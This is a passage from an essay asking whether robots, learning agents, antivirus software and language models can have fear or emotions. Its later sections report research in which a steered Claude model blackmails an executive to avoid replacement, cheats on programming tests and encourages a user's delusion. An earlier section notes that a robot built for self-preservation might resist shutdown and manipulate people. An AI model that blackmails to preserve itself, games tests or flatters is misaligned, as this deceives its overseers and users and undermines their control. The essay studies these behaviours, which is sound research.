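In Adventure Seeker, all the agents with intrinsic fear stopped dying within 14 runs, while ordinary agents kept dying periodically. In Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the result depended on the fear radius. With a short radius, some agents survived for millions of steps and others failed repeatedly. In the bad runs, the fear model gave warnings only for the last five moves before a failure, too late to save the pole. In the better runs, it often gave scores between 0.1 and 0.5, which warned the agent earlier. Lipton and colleagues settled on a radius of 20.

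They also tested agents on three Atari games, counting each lost life as a catastrophe. In Asteroids, the agents with intrinsic fear scored more points and lost fewer lives. In Freeway, a chicken scores only by crossing a busy road. An ordinary agent scored nothing in a few thousand attempts, but an agent with intrinsic fear learned to cross. The penalty probably helped because it gave the agent something to learn from before its first successful crossing. In Seaquest, agents with intrinsic fear scored more but lost lives about as often, perhaps because they had learned to trade lives for points.

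Too much caution could make an agent worse at its task, so Lipton and colleagues prove a limit on the loss. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the best policy is in a dangerous state at most a fraction ε of the time, then an agent with a perfect fear model and a fear factor of λ loses at most λ × ε in average reward. If the best policy is in danger 1% of the time, the loss is at most 0.005 with a fear factor of 0.5, which they used for the Atari games. With a factor of 40, the limit is 0.4, a large share of the maximum reward of 1.

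### Fear, or a danger classifier wired to a penalty

Intrinsic fear partly resembles an animal's fear. After some catastrophes, the agent learns to keep away from the situations that came before them. Its caution varies in degree and can help it avoid repeating those catastrophes.

The fear model has no direct effect on what the agent does when danger is near. The agent chooses its actions using only the main network's estimates, and the fear model only adjusts the targets from which that network learns. Deleting the fear model after training would not change the agent's behaviour. A rabbit that lost its fear, by contrast, would go on eating while a hawk came down. The trained agent is more like a person who takes the long way home because of a fright years ago but no longer thinks about the reason.

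The fear score also does not last. It depends on the state being scored, so a narrow escape does not make the next safe state look more dangerous, except through further training. The score does not interrupt anything either, because the agent maximises a single total in which the penalty is one term. By Simon's standard, the agent's danger classifier and the penalty attached to it do not amount to an emotion.

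An earlier design comes closer to Simon's interrupt, though it doesn't use the word "fear". Hans and colleagues (2008) combined a safety function, which identifies unsafe states, with a backup model that steers away from them, according to Lipton and colleagues. Detecting danger can therefore change which part of the system is in control. If emotions depend on how a system is organised, this design is closer to fear than the one that uses the word.

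The experiments with intrinsic fear are a decade old and used very simple agents, but the objection does not depend on that simplicity. A far more capable agent trained with the same formula could also choose its actions without using the fear model.

### Emotion-like control without consciousness

Borotschnig (2025), in *Synthetic Emotions and Consciousness*, proposes a minimum standard that a machine must meet for "emotion-like" to be more than a label. He defines the term to exclude a program that merely has a variable called "fear".

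One of his examples is an agent that moves through a crowd and needs both company and independence. It first classifies the scene, perhaps as moderately crowded. It then compares each need with its target level, and the gaps produce drives and a positive or negative affective state.

The agent also searches its memory for similar situations. Each stored episode has tags that record the agent's affective state, which responses it favoured and how well things turned out. The memory returns a general leaning, like a hunch, rather than the details of any episode. The agent combines this leaning with its current needs to favour a broad policy such as seeking, avoiding or fleeing. The layout of the crowd determines which movement carries out that policy. Afterwards, the agent checks whether its needs are better met and stores the new episode.

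Part of the affective state is arousal, which controls how decisive the agent is. The controller gives each policy a probability in proportion to

e^(support / temperature),

where support measures how strongly needs and memory favour the policy, and the temperature falls as arousal rises. Suppose fleeing has a support of 2, exploring has a support of 1, and there are no other policies. At a temperature of 1, fleeing has a probability of 73%. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability is 88%. The agent has the same reasons to flee in both cases, but when it is more aroused it is more likely to act on them.

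Unlike the score in intrinsic fear, this affective state helps determine the current action. Borotschnig says that Braitenberg's vehicles do not meet his minimum because they only react. The prey robot and the intrinsic-fear agent would not meet it either, since neither uses tagged memories of past episodes to choose its actions.

It is less clear why an emotion should need such a memory. A newly hatched chick that cowers from the first shadow it sees has no earlier shadow to remember. Borotschnig allows the affective state to come from needs alone when memory returns nothing, so the chick could still qualify as having an emotion if it had a memory to search, even an empty one. But an otherwise identical animal that could never store an episode would not qualify, even if it behaved the same way on that first day, which is a strange result for a theory of what emotions do.

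Borotschnig's main question is whether a machine could have this kind of control without the features that theories of consciousness consider important. He is concerned with access consciousness rather than with feeling. He sets four restrictions:

- The machine must not have a shared workspace that makes all sorts of internal information available to many different parts.
- It must not represent its own internal states.
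- It must not build up a continuous record of its own life from separate episodes.
- Learning must stay within each module, so that no process adjusts several modules together.

Under these restrictions, for example, the machine may display "fear = 0.8" to an engineer, but it must not use that report as an input to its own decisions. Borotschnig argues that a simple controller can obey all four restrictions and still go through every step in the crowd example. He describes it as "too simple to be conscious yet rich enough to be emotional", although he warns against taking the slogan too literally.

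Borotschnig bans a shared workspace but permits narrow signals with a fixed meaning, so he might accept a version of Sloman's alarm that told every part of a system to stop. His restrictions would exclude tertiary emotions, because these depend on a layer that monitors the system's own processes. He suspects that guilt, shame and pride may also be hard to produce under these restrictions, since they seem to involve thoughts about oneself. His argument is therefore more convincing for something like a sudden fright than for the walker's fear that keeps returning days later.

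LeDoux would reject the conclusion even for a sudden fright, because he defines fear as a conscious feeling. Borotschnig objects that such a definition settles the question before anyone has examined a machine. He says his own definition gives only minimum requirements and leaves open whether an emotion also requires consciousness.

This is a fair reply, but it limits what we can conclude from the controller. A machine that meets a minimum requirement for emotions may still have none, although failing to meet it would be a reason to deny that the machine has them. Borotschnig's example is also still very simple, and could be built with little more than weighted sums and a search for similar cases. Someone who doubts that a fading alert level is a little fear will probably have the same doubt about this controller.

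### The antivirus program

By Simon's standard, the antivirus program is not afraid, although it could be part of a system that was. It keeps monitoring while the computer does other work, and it can stop a file from opening, so it meets Simon's two requirements for an interrupt system if we treat the whole computer as the system. But it interrupts very little, blocking only one step in one task.

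The program, considered separately from the computer, has even less to interrupt. It scans files one after another to find malware, so it has no competing concern that it must set aside when it detects a threat.

In Sloman's terms, almost everything the program does is reactive. Running a suspicious file in a virtual machine is a partial exception, because it shows what the file would do before the file runs on the real computer. This is a little like what-if reasoning, but the program does not use the result to compare plans of its own. Nor does it monitor and redirect its own scanning, as a meta-management layer would. If it has any affective state at all, that state is at most "proto-affect".

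The program does not meet Borotschnig's minimum either. It has no needs whose levels rise and fall. When it processes a file similar to an earlier one, it does not consult a stored record of how well its past responses worked.

Adding the fear model from Lipton and colleagues would not change this verdict, because the program already has a classifier and a threshold that reflects how harmful mistakes would be. Giving it several jobs that compete for limited time would do more. Suppose it also had to make backups, install updates and index the user's documents on a slow computer. If a serious infection made it suspend all three jobs, use the freed time to contain the damage, and resume them afterwards, it would have an interrupt much closer to the one Simon described.

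## The view that something must be at stake for the system

Some theorists think a system can have emotions only if events can be good or bad for the system itself. A rabbit that detects a hawk is in danger from it. If malware encrypts a family's photographs, the family loses them, but the antivirus program keeps scanning and is no worse off. These theorists think this is the most important difference between the rabbit and the program.

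People are often afraid on someone else's behalf. A father may be terrified for a child who has run into the road, even while standing safely on the pavement himself. So the fact that the program guards someone else's files does not rule out fear. Defenders of the view need to argue that a system with nothing of its own to lose cannot fear for anyone, because the father's fear draws on capacities that first evolved to keep bodies like his alive.

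### One variable and its limits

Homeostasis is the process that keeps internal variables, such as temperature or energy, within the limits a system needs to survive. A person's core temperature is normally about 37°C. If it falls to 35.5°C, the body corrects it in response to an error signal, which we can write as

error = current value − target = 35.5 − 37 = −1.5.

A person shivers when her body temperature falls below its target and sweats when it rises above it. If these corrections fail and her temperature moves far enough from the target, she dies.

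A thermostat set to 20°C in a room at 16°C also computes an error, −4, and turns on the heating. The arithmetic is the same, but a cold room does the thermostat no harm because, unlike the person's body, the thermostat doesn't depend on the temperature it regulates. *Design for a Brain* (1952) by the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby introduced a more sophisticated device called the homeostat. *Homeostasis as a foundation for adaptive and emotional artificial intelligence* describes how it stayed stable by adjusting its own parameters after a disturbance. This is closer to what an animal does, but failure did the homeostat no harm either.

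### Damasio and Seth on the living body

The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio has long argued that feelings come from regulating a living body. *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle* summarises his theory as saying that pleasant feelings register improving chances of survival and reproduction, and unpleasant ones worsening chances. The most basic feelings, such as hunger, thirst and pain, concern the state of the body. Singer and Damasio (2025), in *The physiology of interoception and its adaptive role in consciousness*, extend this to fear. When an animal meets a predator, its heart speeds up and its body needs more energy, and these changes contribute to the feeling of fear.

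Singer and Damasio trace such feelings to nerve fibres with little or no myelin, the sheath that insulates most fibres carrying sights and sounds and speeds up their signals. Most fibres from the heart, lungs and gut are of this kind, so chemicals in the surrounding tissue can affect them directly. Some parts of the brain also lack the usual barrier between brain tissue and the blood, including one that detects toxins in the blood and may trigger vomiting. Singer and Damasio think that feeling arises from this close mixing of body and nervous system. Their account explains how a brain could monitor its body continuously, but it is less clear why the monitoring should feel like anything.

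They also argue that feelings must be conscious to guide behaviour. However, Damasio and Damasio (2024), in *Sensing, feeling and consciousness*, say that bacteria and plants sense things, respond to them and stay alive without being conscious. If so, an organism can regulate itself without feeling. Damasio and Damasio answer that feeling lets an animal regulate its life by choice. That is plausible for a person deciding whether to see a doctor, but not for shivering, which isn't a choice.

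Damasio therefore agrees with LeDoux that a bacterium is not afraid. But LeDoux places the source of feeling in the cortex, while Damasio, like Panksepp, places it lower in the brain. The case of SM, a patient with a damaged amygdala, gives Damasio some support, since the carbon dioxide that made her panic disturbs a variable the body has to control.

Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, also ties feeling to life. In his book *Being You*, he argues that the brain perceives by predicting its own inputs. When someone looks at a cup, her brain predicts the signals from her eyes and revises the prediction if it is wrong. Her brain also predicts signals from inside her body, but mainly to control her body. If her blood pressure differs from the prediction, the brain can change the blood pressure instead of the prediction. Seth thinks emotions are how we experience this regulation.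 He adds that regulation extends down to single cells, which constantly rebuild themselves, whereas a computer program can stop, move to another machine and resume.

Lundh (2026), in a review of Anil Seth's *Being You. A New Science of Consciousness*, describes the thought experiment that opens the book. Someone offers to replace your brain with a machine that never decays and that nobody could distinguish from your brain from the outside. On Seth's view, the lack of decay may be part of the problem, because a brain that needs no upkeep may have lost the basis of feeling.

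Even if emotions evolved to regulate living bodies, that would not show that only living bodies can have them. Hearts evolved as living tissue, but a mechanical pump can also circulate blood. Seth does not rule out every machine. *Peirce's revenge on the Chinese Room* places him between those who think consciousness depends only on how a system is organised and those who tie it to biology.

### Robots that could come to harm

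In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Man and Damasio (2019) propose building a robot with something to lose. They point out that researchers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals without asking whose goals they are. They argue that an intelligent machine should have its own overriding goal of self-preservation.

Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* explains how a robot might have something at stake. Engineers would build it from soft materials with embedded sensors. If something cut its skin and endangered the parts inside, the robot would detect the damage and start a repair. A neural network would learn to connect what the robot saw and heard with what happened to its body. The robot could then learn what to avoid without a programmer listing every danger.

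Man and Damasio say such machines would have "equivalents to feeling". This could mean states that do the same job as feelings, or states that the robot experiences. The design makes the first more likely, but it does not show that a damaged robot would feel anything.

Science News also reports the idea that a robot has no need for feelings if people keep it charged, connected and at the right temperature. But a patient in intensive care may depend on machines to breathe for her and clean her blood, and she can still be very frightened. A defender of the idea can reply that her capacity for fear developed in a body that had to look after itself. In that case, fear depends partly on history, and a robot with the same present needs as the patient might still lack it.

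The proposal is also dangerous, since a robot that wants to survive has a reason to resist being switched off. Man and Damasio suggest giving it empathy as well. But a robot could know what people feel without caring about it, and could use that knowledge to manipulate them.

### The immune system

The immune system detects bacteria and viruses and attacks them, and a person may die if it fails. It also has some of the properties that Anderson and Adolphs look for in an emotion. A worse infection usually provokes a stronger response, and cells that recognise a virus may protect someone for decades. Yet no one would say that the immune system is afraid of the viruses it attacks.

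One reply is that the person has something to lose, while her immune system is only a part of her. That seems right, since we also say that a person is afraid, not that her amygdala is. But the person may fight off a virus without noticing it. In that case she has something at stake, and part of her detects and removes the threat, but she is not afraid.

If the infection is worse, she may feel ill. Singer and Damasio describe this feeling as continuous, stronger when the infection is more severe, and likely to make her protect herself. Feeling ill is an affective state, although it is not fear. Damasio would say that she feels ill because her nervous system represents the disturbance in her body. A theorist who cares more about organisation could point out that she has stopped working, lost her appetite and gone to bed, so the infection has changed her behaviour as a whole. On either account,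 an affective state requires more than having something at stake.

### Computer security that copies the immune system

In 1994 the computer scientist Stephanie Forrest and her colleagues proposed a way of detecting computer viruses that imitates how the body trains its T cells, a kind of immune cell. T cells mature in an organ called the thymus, where most of those that react strongly to the body's own molecules die, so the survivors are more likely to react to something foreign.

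Forrest's method treats the data it protects as "self" and divides the data into short strings. It then generates random strings as detectors and discards any that match the data. Suppose the data consists of 0010 and 1000, and two strings match if they agree in at least two adjacent positions. The string 1010 agrees with 0010 in the last three positions, so the method discards it. The string 0111 matches neither data string, so the method keeps it as a detector. If a virus later changes 0010 to 0110, the detector 0111 agrees with it in the first three positions, and the method raises an alarm.

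This method can detect a virus that no one has seen before, because it looks for changes instead of known signatures. But it also raises an alarm when the owner edits the file. The body has a similar problem, since food and helpful gut bacteria are foreign but usually harmless. The immunologist Polly Matzinger argued, also in 1994, that the immune system responds mainly to signs of danger, such as chemicals from damaged cells, and not to foreignness itself. Computer scientists including Uwe Aickelin later applied her danger theory to security. They suggested combining evidence of something unfamiliar with signs of trouble in the computer, such as unusual memory use or a program that ends abnormally.

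The version based on danger theory comes closer to detecting harm, because it gives a strange file more weight when something is going wrong. But the programmer still decides what counts as trouble, and the detector loses nothing if it misses an attack. Both systems copy the way immune cells select their targets, but they have no equivalent of the body that can die when the selection fails.

### A battery and a charger

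Many robot vacuum cleaners return to a charger when their battery runs low. Such a robot has an internal variable, a lower limit and an error signal, and it stops working without power. But it has less at stake than a starving animal, because it will work as before once someone recharges it.

Some simulated agents do not get a second chance. Gonçalves (2014), in *Emotional Responses in Artificial Agent-Based Systems*, gives his agents a store of energy and removes any agent whose store reaches zero. The more sophisticated agents compute a "desire to feed":

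desire = 1 − current energy / maximum energy.

An agent with 5 units of energy out of a possible 20 has a desire of 0.75. Each step uses one unit, so after one step without food its desire rises to 0.8. If it has only one unit left, it stays still, because another step would kill it. The agents also have a "fear", which stops them from attacking a stronger agent for its energy.

These agents can lose everything within the simulation, but only because a line of code removes them when their energy reaches zero. If Gonçalves deleted that line, an agent could continue with no energy. A rabbit's need for food does not depend on a rule that someone could delete.

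A better test would be a robot that learned throughout its life and stored everything it learned in memory that went blank when the power failed. Without a backup, an empty battery would permanently erase what it had learned. This robot would have more to lose than a vacuum cleaner, but it is still not obvious that the loss would be bad for the robot. A candle flame also goes out for good when the wax runs out, and nothing is bad for the flame. Unlike the flame, the robot monitors its energy and acts to preserve itself, which gives us some reason to say that it has a stake.

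Other theorists would require much more. *A Traditional Scientific Perspective on the Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness* describes a disagreement between two supporters of a biological theory of consciousness. Feinberg insists that consciousness requires life because they defined it that way. The other would accept that a machine could be conscious if, among other things, it could find its own sustenance and survive in nature. The second position is more useful here, because we cannot learn from a definition whether a machine without life would be missing anything.

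### Goals that a designer can change

A functionalist, who identifies mental states by what they do, may doubt that a machine needs a body to have a stake. Parks, Atluru and colleagues (2025), in *Why We Need a New Framework for Emotional Intelligence in AI*, suggest that an AI system could represent an event as threatening an important goal, and that this could work as an appraisal does in a person. They do not think the system would feel anything. But if fear is a functional state, a goal that governs what the system notices, remembers and does might give it enough of a stake. It need not matter that a designer chose the goal, since a rabbit did not choose to value its own survival either. *Can artificial systems become conscious?* adds that a simulated process may differ physically from a biological one and still perform a similar function.

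The usual reply is that a designer can change the machine's goal without harming the machine. If an engineer programs the vacuum cleaner to ignore its battery, it will run until the battery is flat without any sign of conflict. If a drug removes a rabbit's hunger, the rabbit loses the goal of eating but still needs food and will starve without it. The vacuum cleaner has no such need apart from its goal.

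But a goal can be real even if someone could change it. If a drug cured a man's fear of heights, we would not conclude that he had never been afraid. The rejoinder is more convincing as a point about what happens when the system fails, which is why the soft robot is a better candidate than the vacuum cleaner. An engineer could delete the robot's goal of avoiding cuts, but a cut would still damage it.

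Man, Damasio and Neven (2022), in *Need is All You Need*, make a related criticism of earlier "homeostatic" machines. They say that designers programmed those systems to keep arbitrary numbers within a range, and that a system's mistakes did not impair its own operation. At best, a designer selected the more successful members of a simulated population, which is also how Herrera and Moffat evolved their prey robot.

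Man and colleagues instead built a neural network whose ability to learn depends on what it classifies. It labels pictures of handwritten digits, and its learning rate sets how much it changes after each example. The digits 0 to 4 can lower this rate, and 5 to 9 can raise it. At regular intervals, such as every hundred pictures, the program accepts or rejects the current digit's effect. It first simulates itself at the old and new rates and compares how accurately each version classifies recent pictures.

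The researchers then repeatedly swapped the labels of two digits, so that pictures of a zero might count as nines. When they swapped labels after every hundred pictures, the accuracy of a network with a constant learning rate fell almost to chance, while the homeostatic network kept improving. When the labels never changed, the constant-rate network did slightly better.

Vulnerability may not have produced the benefit. The researchers compared their network with one whose learning rate was constant and one whose rate drifted at random, but not with one that could choose a better rate without needing the right digit, or with standard methods of adjusting the rate. Their network may have done well because it could adapt its learning rate, and needing the right digit may even have been a handicap.

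The researchers' published pseudocode, an outline of their program, also has a problem. It changes the learning rate according to the digit the network identifies, not the digit it was shown. If the network mistakes a 3 for an 8, the 3 can raise its learning rate as an 8 would. A rabbit that mistakes a poisonous plant for clover gets no such benefit. If the experiments followed the pseudocode, the network was less exposed to the consequences of its errors than the researchers suggest.

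### Homeostatic drives in current machines

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Emotion*, surveyed attempts to build emotions into AI systems. They use "artificial emotion" to mean emotional states that form part of how a system represents things and makes decisions, but do not claim that the system feels these states as a person would. They rate homeostatic drives, internal needs that lead a machine to preserve itself, as "absent".

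The survey gives a higher rating, "early", to a kind of battery "anxiety" in the iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot. "Early" means that a single laboratory has built a prototype or done a preliminary study. According to the survey, the robot reduces some activities and moves more cautiously as its power runs down, because an empty battery would stop it from finishing its task. The robot therefore needs energy for the sake of its task, whereas an animal needs energy to stay alive, whether or not it has a task.

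The rating of "absent" may be slightly too harsh, since Gonçalves's agents have a simple need for energy and Man and colleagues' network depends on its inputs to adjust its learning. But both exist only in software and have no body that their mistakes could damage. The survey gives no example of a robot like the one Man and Damasio proposed.

Li and colleagues consider emotion unnecessary for machines that do narrow tasks, and they want designers to be able to disable an emotional mechanism that conflicts with safety. A machine with real needs would complicate this, because disabling the mechanism would leave the needs in place. For example, a soft robot might be easier to control if it could no longer register damage, but it would also be easier to destroy.

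### The antivirus program

On this view, the antivirus program is not afraid, because it has nothing of its own to lose. If it misses a virus, its owner may lose years of work, but the program's condition does not get worse. It has no internal variable that it must keep within limits to go on working.

The best argument that antivirus software has a stake is that malware often tries to disable it, and many products guard their own files and processes against this. Such a program does detect threats to itself. But its makers built in this protection so that it could keep protecting the computer, and if malware deletes the program, the owner can install an identical copy. If the makers removed the self-protection, the program would scan files as before.

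The computer is a slightly better candidate, since excessive heat can damage its processor. Many computers measure their processor's temperature and slow the processor down or switch it off before it gets too hot. Malware that secretly uses the processor to mine cryptocurrency can raise the temperature, so an infection can threaten the machine itself. But the antivirus program in our example does not use the temperature to judge files and would treat the malware the same way if the processor stayed cool.

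## What has been found inside language models

The engineers discussed so far built a mechanism into their robots and agents and then called it fear, anxiety or need. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, instead acquire most of their internal structure from training on text. Researchers therefore have to look inside a trained model to find out what it contains, much as Vinograd and colleagues had to look inside a mouse's brain.

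A language model turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a long list of numbers, passes the list through a series of layers that update it, and uses the result to choose the next token. In the first stage of training, the model learns to predict text that people have written. In the second, its developer trains it to write the part of a helpful assistant. The company Anthropic calls its assistant Claude.

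Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, argue that the first stage makes it useful for a model to represent emotions. An angry customer writes a different letter from a satisfied one, so a model that represents the customer's anger will predict the letter better. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, looked for such representations in the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5.

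### Finding an emotion vector

The team started with 171 words for emotions, including "afraid", "calm" and "desperate". For each word, they had the model write 1,200 stories about a character feeling that emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics. They told the model not to use the word or its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the emotion through actions, bodily sensations, dialogue and the situation.

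They then fed the stories back through the model and recorded its internal activity from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. They averaged this activity over all the stories for each emotion. Much of each average was activity that any story produces, so they subtracted the average across all the emotions. They also recorded the model's activity on neutral dialogues, found the main directions in which it varied, and removed those too. The result was an emotion vector, a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to an emotion concept.

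Suppose the activity consisted of only two numbers. If it averaged (5, 3) over the stories about fear and (4, 1) over all the stories, the difference would be (1, 2). If neutral text varied only in the first number, the team would set that number to zero, leaving (0, 2) as the vector for "afraid". They would then read the "afraid" signal at any token by measuring how far the activity there pointed in that direction.

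The vectors also responded to new text. When a user wrote that someone was breaking into their apartment and their phone was almost dead, the "afraid" signal was strong just before the model's reply. The vectors for similar emotions pointed in similar directions. The vectors differed most along a line from fear and panic to joy and optimism, and an emotion's position on that line correlated at 0.81 with human ratings of pleasantness, where 1 would be perfect. Sofroniew and colleagues do not find this surprising, because they expect a much simpler analysis of the same stories to show a similar pattern.

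### A rising dose of Tylenol

A frightening story contains frightening vocabulary even if the word "afraid" never appears, so the vectors might respond only to words. To test this, the team wrote messages in which only a number changed. In one, a user said "I just took X mg of tylenol for my back pain", with X ranging from safe to dangerous. Tylenol is a brand of paracetamol, a painkiller that can destroy the liver in an overdose. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the research, reports that the "afraid" signal rose and the "calm" signal fell as the dose approached life-threatening levels.

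In another version, the user had taken either 1,000 or 8,000 mg, felt great, and wanted help getting more. The "terrified" signal showed no clear difference between the doses in early layers. In later layers it was higher for 8,000 mg, and the difference was largest just before the model's reply. The user was cheerful at both doses, so the signal reflected a danger the user had apparently missed rather than simply copying the user's mood.

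This is good evidence that the model combines the number with what it has learned about the drug, but weaker evidence that the model is afraid. A pharmacist reading the same message would recognise the danger but might not be afraid. The danger is also to the user, not to the model. On the judgement theory, the model could be afraid for the user, as a father can be for his child, but only if it valued the user's safety, and a rising signal does not show that it does.

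### Turning the signals up and down

A signal that tracks danger might not affect what the model does. The team tested this by steering, which means adding or subtracting a vector while the model runs and observing what changes.

Researchers measured a language model's preferences among 64 activities by asking it to choose between every pair, in both orders. They used the resulting 4,032 choices (64 × 63) to score each activity with the Elo rating system, best known from chess. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Activities that produced a stronger "blissful" signal tended to score higher, and those with a stronger "hostile" signal tended to score lower.

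The team then added a vector while the model read half of the activities, and added nothing for the other half. Adding "blissful" raised the scores by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. If the scores work like chess ratings, a model that had chosen an activity over another half the time would now choose it about 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile". The team added the vector only at the words that described the activity, so part of the effect may come from making the activity itself seem more or less pleasant.

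In the blackmail experiment, the model played Alex, an email assistant at a simulated company. It read in the company's emails that another AI system would soon replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement was having an affair. The team steered the model throughout each run by adding or subtracting a vector about 5% as long as the model's typical activity.

| Change to the model's activity | Runs with blackmail |
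|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Add "desperate" | 72% |
| Subtract "calm" | 66% |
| Subtract "desperate" | 0% |
| Add "calm" | 0% |

The experiment used an earlier version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the final version too readily identified the situation as a test. Anthropic says the released model rarely blackmails. The percentages therefore measure the effect of the vectors in this scenario, not how often users should expect blackmail.

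Adding "happy" and adding "sad" both reduced blackmail, so the effects did not depend only on whether an emotion was positive or negative. Adding a little "angry" increased blackmail, but adding a lot made the model reveal the affair to the whole company and so lose its leverage. Subtracting "nervous" also increased blackmail, and the model then expressed fewer moral reservations. Nervousness can similarly make a person cautious.

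The team found similar effects in seven programming tasks with tests that the model could pass only by cheating. The model could admit this or cheat. As the researchers moved from subtracting "desperate" to adding it, the rate of cheating rose from about 5% to about 70%. Making the same change with "calm" lowered the rate from about 65% to about 10%.

In one of these tasks, the model had to write code that summed a list of numbers faster than any legitimate solution could. It could cheat by checking whether the first few numbers were evenly spaced and, if they were, applying a formula to the whole list. This passed the tests but would give wrong answers for lists that were evenly spaced only at the start. When the team added the "desperate" vector, the model cheated every time, compared with 30% of the time without steering, yet its writing showed no obvious desperation. The vector therefore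 did more than make the model use emotional language.

Steering also affected how the model treated people. Without steering, it politely challenged a user who believed their paintings predicted disasters. With "loving" added, it encouraged the belief and called it a gift. In similar tests, adding "afraid", "angry" or "desperate" made the replies harsher.

### Whose emotion it is

Sofroniew and colleagues call these effects "functional emotions", meaning patterns of expression and behaviour that are modelled on human emotions and produced by representations of emotion concepts. They do not claim that the model experiences anything.

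The same vectors respond to the emotions of users, fictional characters and the assistant. The team found one set of directions for the emotions of whoever is currently speaking and another for those of the other person in the conversation, but neither set was specific to the assistant. They got similar results when they replaced the human and the assistant with two people with ordinary names. A novelist also uses one concept of fear for all her characters, but she can be afraid herself. The team found no separate signal for the assistant's own fear but could not rule one out.

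The second stage of training changes how strongly the vectors respond. When a user asked how the model felt about Anthropic withdrawing it from use, a version from before this stage wrote that it had no strong "fear of being shut down". The finished model wrote that, if it had continuous experience, there would be "something unsettling about obsolescence", and its "brooding" vector responded more strongly. Unlike an antivirus program that displays "I am frightened", the finished model has an internal signal that matches its words. But training affected both the words and the signal, so their agreement does not show that the model feels uneasy.

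### Whether anything lasts

The team also looked for a persistent signal that tracked a character's emotion even when the character was not expressing it. They used dialogues in which a character showed an emotion, hid it or talked about something unrelated, and trained a classifier to identify the character's emotion from the model's activity. With 15 emotions to choose from, its accuracy ranged from 39% to 83%, compared with about 7% for guessing.

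The classifier looked promising but worked poorly on ordinary documents. The passages that activated it most contained little recognisable emotion, so it may have learned quirks of the training dialogues. The team concluded that they had no evidence of a lasting neural state representing the assistant's emotion.

The model can still use information from earlier tokens when it processes each new one, through a process called attention. In one experiment, a user said that their marriage had been either "really hard" or "really good" lately, then described an anniversary party in identical words. In the later layers, the "happy" signal differed somewhat between the two versions throughout the identical description, and the difference was large just before the reply.

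We could compare the model to a woman who has no lasting moods but rereads her diary before every sentence she speaks. After bad news she might sound sad for hours, even though she felt no sadness between readings. If emotions are functional states, as Adolphs and Andler believe, this could count as persistence, provided the effects were lasting and widespread enough.

Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that persistence may be the wrong thing to look for in this kind of network. It seems better to keep persistence as a criterion but test for it in behaviour, for example by checking whether a frightening message changes how the model handles an unrelated request twenty messages later. The party experiment shows an effect over only a sentence or two.

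### Other models and simpler explanations

Other researchers have looked for the same patterns in models whose internal activity anyone can inspect. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues at ETH Zurich (2026) studied two much smaller models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. They used the same 171 emotions but only nine stories per emotion, and had each model write its own stories.

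The main direction among the emotion vectors again matched human ratings of valence, with correlations of up to 0.76 in Apertus and 0.83 in Gemma. The correlation with arousal, the intensity of an emotion, was weaker and depended on the stories used. It reached 0.45 and 0.41 with Gemma's stories but never exceeded 0.21 with those from Apertus. The valence pattern appeared in the later layers of Apertus and the earlier layers of Gemma. The representations are therefore not unique to Claude, but van der Ben and colleagues did not test whether steering with them changes behaviour.

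The representations may also require much less than a language model. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, used static word embeddings, which give each word a fixed list of numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it. He represented each story as the average of its words' lists, ignoring word order. The original stories were not public, so he used stories about 12 emotions that another model had written from the same instructions.

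This simple method matched 41–51% of new stories to the right emotion, compared with about 8% for random guessing. Using only the list for the emotion word, with no example stories, it matched 28–33%. Banning the word "desperate" from a story does not remove other words associated with desperation. One of Anthropic's stories describes a man who has lost his job and his wife and is about to be arrested, and many of the words used to describe his situation often occur near "desperate" in ordinary text.

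Tagliabue and colleagues reported that 25 language models contained a direction that separated sentences about pain from sentences about fear, bad moods and other things. Barenholtz found that averaged word lists also gave a pain sentence a higher score than a comparison sentence 85–88% of the time. The language models did so 91–100% of the time and were clearly better at telling pain from intense pleasure. Their advantage could come from richer word associations or from something of a different kind, and Barenholtz's comparison cannot fully distinguish between these explanations.

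These results weaken the evidence from the stories and from the geometry of the vectors, but they do not explain the effects of steering or the Tylenol result, where the wording stays nearly constant. Barenholtz himself points to these two findings as the more promising evidence about what happens in a model.

### Goldenberg and Gross's objection

In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) argue that even steering does not show that Claude has functional emotions. They think a system with an emotion must interpret situations flexibly and then reorganise how it works as a whole, but it does not need a body or conscious feeling. When someone becomes afraid, for example, her attention narrows, she makes decisions faster and she becomes more motivated to escape. Goldenberg and Gross think the vectors represent the meanings of emotion words and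 do not reorganise the model in this way.

Goldenberg and Gross doubt that a language model's vector for "afraid" is a sign of fear, partly because the vector is too consistent. Brain-imaging studies have not found a distinct pattern of activity that reliably accompanies each human emotion, and the same emotion can involve different patterns in different people and situations.

However, the team produced each vector by averaging activity over 1,200 stories, and an average can be stable even if the individual cases differ greatly. Also, if we identify emotions by their causes and effects, it should not matter whether the same internal pattern appears every time. In mice, Vinograd and colleagues found a consistent pattern that tracked an aggressive state, and its consistency helped them study it. A consistent vector also doesn't imply a rigid response to situations, since the "afraid" signal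 changed when only the dose changed.

A weaker version of the argument is more convincing. Finding a separate vector for each emotion word does not show that the model has a separate emotion for each, because the model would also need to distinguish the words just to understand them. A historian can understand medieval fears of damnation very well without sharing them.

They also argue that the computation that produces each token always has the same structure. They infer that emotion cannot narrow the model's attention, speed up its decisions or cause a lasting change in how it processes information.

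A language model takes the same fixed sequence of steps for every token, but that doesn't rule out fear narrowing its attention or speeding up its decisions. At each token, the model recalculates how much weight to give each earlier token, so its attention could narrow to signs of danger without any change in its structure. The model can also write ten tokens or ten thousand before acting, so it would decide faster if fear made it act after fewer tokens.

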